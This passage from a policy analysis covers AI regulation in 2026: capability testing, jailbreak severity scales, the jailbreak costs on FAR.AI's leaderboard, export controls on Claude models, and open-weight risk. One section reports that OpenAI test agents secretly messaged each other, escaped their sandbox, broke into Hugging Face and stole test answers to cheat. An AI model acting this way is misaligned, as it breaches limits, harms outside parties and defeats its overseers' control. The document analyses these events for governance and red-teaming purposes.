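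California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, but the law doesn't require the developer to fine-tune the model or assume any particular attacker. As Stelling and colleagues note, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law therefore covers latent capability only if the developer has promised to test for it, and the developer is less likely to violate that promise if it is vague.

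The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 came closer to a standard based on modification. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model, combine it with other software or run it with more computing power in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It did not specify whose modifications counted or what they could cost. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely to match California's law, which has no equivalent clause.

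President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

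The order neither requires the NSA to test a modified model nor prevents it from doing so. The agency knows well how well-funded attackers work, so it might choose a more realistic budget than a developer would. However, a developer cannot check its own model against a secret test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA switched off the safeguards or how many attempts it allowed. Secrecy has a benefit, since publishing the tasks could reveal weaknesses and let developers train on the answers. But it would be a serious defect in a rule with penalties, for much the same reason that Judge O'Connor objected to the firearms factors. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that became dangerous in biology after an afternoon's fine-tuning could fall outside it.

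### Accidents during tests with reduced safeguards

Testing a model's latent capability requires creating the dangerous version of the model, or at least disabling some of its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks. To estimate their maximum ability, the company had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from the public. To cheat on the test, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network, used it to reach the internet, and took test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

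The reduced safeguards were only part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving messages for each other in a shared system and found ways to access the internet. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams, and it believes the habit spread from there. It also found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate forms of cheating.

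Trying to elicit maximum performance made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that used exceptionally large amounts of computing power did most of the damage. The extra computation gave them more time to look for a way out after legitimate approaches had failed.

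OpenAI had several chances to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The company rebuilt the affected system in early July and restarted its tests without understanding how the agents had been communicating. It linked its models to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

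The incident also shows how a test score can mislead. If a model breaks into a real company to steal the answer to a hacking task, its score doesn't show whether it can do the task. But the break-in is much stronger evidence of dangerous ability than most benchmarks provide.

Testers need to distinguish safeguards that limit what a model will answer from those that limit where it can act. To measure hacking ability, they have to remove refusals and the filters on dangerous requests, but they can still isolate the model from the internet, monitor it live and stop a run. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, but the isolation depended on software that the models were able to attack. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework had warned that a model able to defeat sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

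OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring, and has restricted access to the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes sandboxes the main protection during research. Testers could also give models an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, because the worst behaviour began when agents were stuck.

In biology tests, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about pathogens is unlikely to break into another company, but anyone who stole its weights would get the results of an expensive modification for free. Wallace and colleagues did not publish the weights of their modified gpt-oss and described their methods only in outline.

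A law requiring every developer to test modified models would increase both dangers unless it also set conditions for containing the models and for storing or destroying the modified weights. Small developers would find these conditions hardest to meet because they may lack a properly isolated network and the staff to monitor it around the clock. Government testers could do some of the testing for them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, but those institutions would then have their own collection of dangerous models to protect.

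## Safeguards on hosted models: the June 2026 export order and scales for rating a jailbreak

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the filters quickly or withdraw the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, note that providers of hosted models can and usually do add layers of defence beyond the model's own safety training.

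The effort needed to get past these defences can therefore change quickly. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at Britain's AISI, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Testers still broke every model they tried, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much more resistant, since scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The improvement came from engineering work on the safeguards, so a developer who stops investing in them can't expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

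A rating of a hosted model needs a date and a description of the safeguards in place then. In June 2026 the US government restricted two hosted models after learning of a single jailbreak, and it lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A regulator who looked only at the weights would regard the two as the same product.

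Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

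On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

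By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic puts its success rate at over 99%. Even a 1% failure rate would matter if an attacker could try indefinitely. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63% after 100 attempts. But the developer of a hosted model can see those attempts and close the account long before the hundredth. Anthropic adds that the few answers that do get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so ordinary users bear part of the cost of the fix.

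### Disagreement about the danger

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so accounts of its concern are second-hand. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, writes that a US company had told senior officials about a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

Anthropic gives a much milder account. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that was demonstrated. The argument is that the bypass added very little if an attacker could already get the same help from a publicly available model. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing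 centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The argument is sound for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but a few easy examples can't show what the same technique would have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder code. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe how it tested this or how much guidance it gave the weaker models. It also had an interest in getting its product back on sale. The government published no evidence that anyone could check.

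Anthropic's explanation of the episode depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but doesn't unlock anything dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor.

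The distinction is useful because simply counting jailbreaks would penalise cautious developers. Blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to get past the block without doing harm. But the distinction also lets the developer decide which successful attacks matter. Vulnerability finding is a difficult case, since defenders need it as much as attackers do. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws only when other widely available models cannot find them easily, so the line between permitted and dangerous help moves as those models improve.

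Outside critics objected mostly to how the government had acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce often sends companies private "is-informed" letters, which tell them that they need a licence for particular transactions, such as chip sales to China. But this letter was unprecedented in its breadth, and it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models might face similar restrictions. Without that information, other developers could not have known how strong their safeguards had to be.

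### The legal grounds

Commerce cited two sources of authority in the letter, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

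Mayer Brown questions whether these powers extend that far. The 2025 export rule covered model weights, whereas this letter seemed to cover the models themselves. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

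The doubt with the widest consequences is whether remote access counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If BIS's earlier advice is right, export law is a poor basis for regulating jailbreaks of hosted models, because the user receives only the model's answers.

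### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after Fable 5 returned. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

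The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
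| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain measures whether a jailbreak's output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization measures whether using the jailbreak takes skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak could give professional hackers valuable help but be too fiddly for most of them to use.

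If the four scores are *g*, *b*, *w* and *d*, in the order of the table, and *f* is the conversion from total score to level, the initial level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring ends, no matter how broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, evaluators can raise the computed level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another one.

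Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A secret technique that exposes one catastrophic flaw could get the same total as a well-known trick that is slightly useful for many tasks. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting evaluators raise the level when a single output is severe enough to need a response, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software.

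Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain and the level would both be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

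This is a reasonable way to measure what a jailbreak adds, and a standard based on ease of modification treats the baseline the same way. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably also score zero, since weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale, drafted by the company that makes the two models, would then rate the bypass as informational even though it led the government to restrict both models worldwide.

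Anthropic counts other widely available AI models among an attacker's existing tools, so the baseline for scoring a jailbreak moves as new models are released. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a competitor's better-protected model will score lower, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Scores could therefore fall while the total amount of dangerous help available rises, even if each score is correct.

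### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, also proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system's criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to axes in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had compared Anthropic's version to CVSS that summer.

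Comparing jailbreaks to software flaws is only partly helpful. A software flaw generally affects particular numbered versions of a program, and customers can check which version they have. But the developer of a hosted model can change its filters without changing the model's name, so a jailbreak's rating may be out of date before anyone outside the company knows.

The more important change is in who backs the scale. Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, listed six member firms in June testimony: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, member firms share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A common scale would help them agree on which reports are urgent. But SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was not on Meserole's list, and in outside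 tests Grok was among the easiest leading models to jailbreak.

### The cost of breaking four models

Those tests come from FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that published a leaderboard of safeguards in July 2026. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks under nearly identical conditions on four hosted models. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known components, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried the jailbreaks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

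| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The last column is the closest yet to a published cost to threshold for hosted models. In simplified form, it is calculated like Irregular's cost per success, by dividing the cost of testing one candidate by *p*, the share of candidates that are universal. For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random candidates was universal. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost fell to $24 for hacking alone.

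The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the cost, inferred from a thousand failures rather than from a working jailbreak. Those failures don't prove that *p* is zero. If 0.3% of all candidates were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05). The bound is calculated from the largest value of *p* that remains plausible after the failures. Another thousand failures would roughly double it, so it partly reflects how long the testers searched. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this type to find.

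The expert's results show how much the reference actor's skill matters. Of the 500 jailbreaks the expert assembled, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. The dollar figures apply to someone who has FAR.AI's software but no particular skill in using it. For a skilled attacker, the computing cost of breaking either model would be trivial.

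Some of the study's methods probably made the models look safer than they are. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, while wrongly counting about 2% of failures as successes. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They note that these can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The study may also have overstated the danger in some cases, because the human reviewers were not experts in weapons or hacking. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, so some of the answers they counted as successful jailbreaks may have been wrong.

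FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of July 13, a few weeks after the government had restricted it. The model tied for the best result in a comparison where another company's model was jailbroken for $58. Anthropic had already added the new classifier, so the result can't settle the argument about the June version. The Amazon bypass might not have affected the ranking either, because the leaderboard counts only universal jailbreaks and Anthropic classed that one as minor.

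The safeguards of individual models also improved unevenly across fields. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. A single rating for each model would not show this difference between fields.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer has to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types reliably produces usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Other developers have publicly described and already use every defence needed. Timm and colleagues call the standard a floor, since a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks protection that competitors have shown to be practical. FAR.AI suggests that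 governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

Other organisations use different units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In reports from November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because a single success in Gray Swan's test may not be a reusable technique.

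### Ratings as legal thresholds

The scale rates a jailbreak rather than a model, so a legislature would have to decide what legal consequences a rating should have. One option is a duty to respond, such as fixing any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above within a set number of days. Anthropic already promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The scale suits this purpose fairly well because it is meant to separate urgent reports from trivial ones, and it doesn't matter if a score is out of date a month later.

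Using the same scores to decide whether the public may have access to a model would be much harder to defend. The discoverability score can go from lowest to highest in an afternoon if someone posts the technique online. A researcher could therefore push the total past a legal threshold by publishing a finding, without any change to the model, and the developer could bring it back down with a patch a few days later. Companies could not plan around such a threshold, and their customers could lose access as suddenly as they did on June 12.

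A cost figure is more stable and easier to write into a rule. A regulator could require, for example, that a standard search costing $10,000 finds no universal jailbreak. This would specify the budget and roughly the skill of the reference actor, both of which the June order left out. But the result depends on the search software, and the regulator would face the same dilemma over secrecy as the NSA does with its classified hacking tests. FAR.AI compromised by describing the types of attack and withholding some of the attacks.

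Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it for free, so a rule for hosted models would need to limit how long the developer takes to block a jailbreak, as well as set a minimum cost for finding one.

Any of these thresholds would reward developers whose models refuse too much. A model that declined every question about chemistry would do very well on FAR.AI's test but be useless to a chemistry teacher. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that would catch this problem because it also measures how well models answer harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier involved the same tradeoff because it blocks more harmless requests, but the company has not published how many more.

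It matters who does the grading, because a developer who wants to play down a problem can give a zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring. The rule that evaluators may only raise a CJS level doesn't prevent this, because the zero comes earlier. Capability gain takes the most judgment of the four scores, since it depends on which other models and tools count as available and how hard anyone tried to get the same result from them. The June dispute was about this judgment, and an honest developer and an honest official could have reached different answers.

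Researchers who report jailbreaks already complain about how developers judge their reports. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI and is one of the leaderboard's authors, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many of the developers it would grade, which a regulator would want to know before adopting its standard.

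Moving the scale from one company to an industry group would make it harder for a developer to excuse its own product, but the group would still set the standard for its members. The same would be true of a new standards body that, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create without government oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, considers having third parties assess the companies' safety and security practices instead.

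The 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further. It would have US government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and have independent examiners stationed inside the companies check their safeguards. These examiners could rerun a developer's comparison with weaker models, which nobody outside the company could do in June. But government grading would not by itself make the reasoning public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that the White House is not releasing its own framework for evaluating advanced models, so a developer who disagreed with a result under it would have as little published reasoning to challenge as Anthropic's customers had when they lost access to Fable 5.

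## Open weights: what is already available, and who answers for later changes

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that weaker, publicly available models could find the same software flaws. Developers of open-weight models can make a similar argument before a release, but a mistake is more serious in their case because they can't take the weights back. A standard based on ease of modification therefore has to specify what counts as already available and who is responsible when someone else modifies a published model.

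### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant reference point. An open model that gives accurate information about a pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step assessment of the risk from open models. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against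 these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies can't show by themselves that open models increase the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

The marginal risk of open models also varies by threat. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and non-experts could then use the result. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at this with open models and because defenders could use the same tools.

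That second judgment is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Because they stated these assumptions, later analysts can see which to re-examine.

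The argument for counting only marginal risk is that a restriction has costs, and they are wasted if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the notation used for latent capability, let 𝒜 be the set of models the reference actor can already use. The capability that a new model *M* adds at budget *B* is

$$\Delta_B(M) = L_B(M) - \max_{A\in\mathcal{A}} L_B(A)$$

Evaluators have to modify the existing models as well as the new one, which OpenAI did not do when it tested gpt-oss. Even a correct comparison covers only part of marginal risk, which also depends on how well society can defend itself.

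### The 2024 recommendation to monitor

The US government adopted this approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which Executive Order 14110 had requested. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with public weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technology and from smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

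After reviewing 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that it could not determine from the evidence whether restrictions were warranted. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models trailed closed ones, set thresholds and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not justify distributing an unsafe open model. It also admitted that monitoring has a weakness, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. The evidence for a restriction may therefore arrive only after a dangerous model is public.

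### Small steps and permanent releases

A baseline that includes every earlier release can excuse a gradual rise to any level of danger. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a dangerous-task test with a threshold of 60, and that a regulator allows any release that adds less than 5 points to what is available. If each new model adds 4 points, the best available score after *n* releases is

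$$S_n = 40 + 4n$$

The fifth release reaches the threshold, although none of the five broke the rule. Later models of the same strength then add no dangerous ability that isn't already public. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about gpt-oss.

A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's definition of High, prevents this. But over time, it would restrict more and more models that add nothing to what people can already download. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a moving one for deciding whether restricting it would still do any good.

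Errors in published weights are also hard to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will install a fix, and that companies building on the model inherit its flaws. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which the report describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But existing copies can still circulate. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

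The effect of removing models from hosting sites suggests that availability is a matter of degree. A second dangerous model may therefore add risk even if it adds no capability to the first, because it may be easier to find or cheaper to run, and hosting sites would have to remove both.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of open models' lag measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of the best open one. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. By May 2026 its estimate was four months, a gap in capability it compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other testers have found longer lags. CAISI, for example, found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

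| Estimate | Date | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | May 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A single model's lag can vary by task. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading model released five months earlier. In a long simulated attack, it did worse than a second-tier model that was seven months older. Developers may also tune their models for well-known public tests, in which case the lag on unfamiliar work would be longer. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites common estimates that the lag is six months to a year, and finds open models noticeably less useful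 for general work in theoretical physics.

It is also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI's internal tests of open models from most of 2025 had shown a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed by its measure, but Epoch AI's overall estimate grew slightly. Moonshot AI announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights on November 4, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The model reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its lag behind the best closed models could therefore be longer than three months.

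All of these figures describe the past, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But if the lag stays under a year, a dangerous result from a hosted model is early warning that people may soon be able to download a similar model without the safeguards. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

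### Foreign availability

If one country restricts its developers and another does not, the restriction may delay attackers only until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. Export law has long dealt with this problem under the name "foreign availability". Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a product has foreign availability if a non-American source offers something of comparable quality, a buyer in the country concerned can get it, and the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective.

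Officials might have to estimate a foreign factory's output of a machine tool, but a published model can be copied without limit, so the harder question is whether its quality is comparable. Suppose that, after modification, an American model scores 75 on the dangerous-task test and a Chinese one scores 62, with the threshold still at 60. If the control is meant to keep any model above 60 away from novices, it has already failed because the Chinese model is available. But if the extra 13 points would allow much worse attacks, the two models are not comparable and the control still achieves something.

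Even after a finding of foreign availability, the President could traditionally keep a control in place for national security reasons while the government tried to persuade the other supplier to adopt it too. For open weights, that supplier would mostly be China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

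### The 2026 debate over Chinese models

On July 27, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Washington was already considering a ban on Chinese models. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and do nothing about hacking, since everyone else could still download the models. This foreign-availability argument is a strong one against a purely American ban.

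Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights that month. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of them sells access to a closed frontier model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do, did not sign. Whether a company signed closely matches its commercial interests, so the list is weak evidence about the risk.

In August the White House gave companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and submission is voluntary, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Open-weight models could be added later if there is a breakthrough in their capabilities.

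Open-weight models are the easiest to modify, so by that standard, exempting them leaves out the models that most need testing. The exemption has a reasonable defence: new abilities have generally appeared first in closed models, so testing those gives the earliest warning. But this defence depends on open models continuing to lag behind closed ones, and on someone testing each open model before its weights are public.

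The administration has since considered milder measures. Chinese open-weight developers have been accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones, but by October the administration had not put any of them on the Entity List for this. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes support for American open models and limits on government purchases instead. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might change what companies buy, but attackers could still download the same models.

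### When a modifier takes over the duties

Kapoor and colleagues observe that the division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model is unclear and lacks established norms. Some legislators have tried to settle the question with a size threshold above which a modified model counts as a new one.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable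 harm.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources, but it did not count other covered models as public sources. So a developer could not have excused a dangerous model by showing that a competitor's covered model gave the same information.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original training used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

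An imaginary example shows how far these lines are from the modifications that remove safeguards. A developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, at a cost of more than $100 million, and publishes the weights. By the 6*ND* formula, training takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A stranger then fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens to remove its refusals, which takes

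$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{7} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

If each rented GPU performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour, the job takes about 83 GPU-hours and costs about $330. Splitting such a large model across many chips would waste some computing power, but even a tenfold increase in cost would barely affect the comparison.

| Rule | Line for the modifier | Line divided by the $330 job |
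|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, computation | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 250,000 |
| SB 1047, cost | $10 million | About 30,000 |
| EU guidelines, one third of this model's training | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | About 280,000 |
| EU guidelines, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | About 28,000 |

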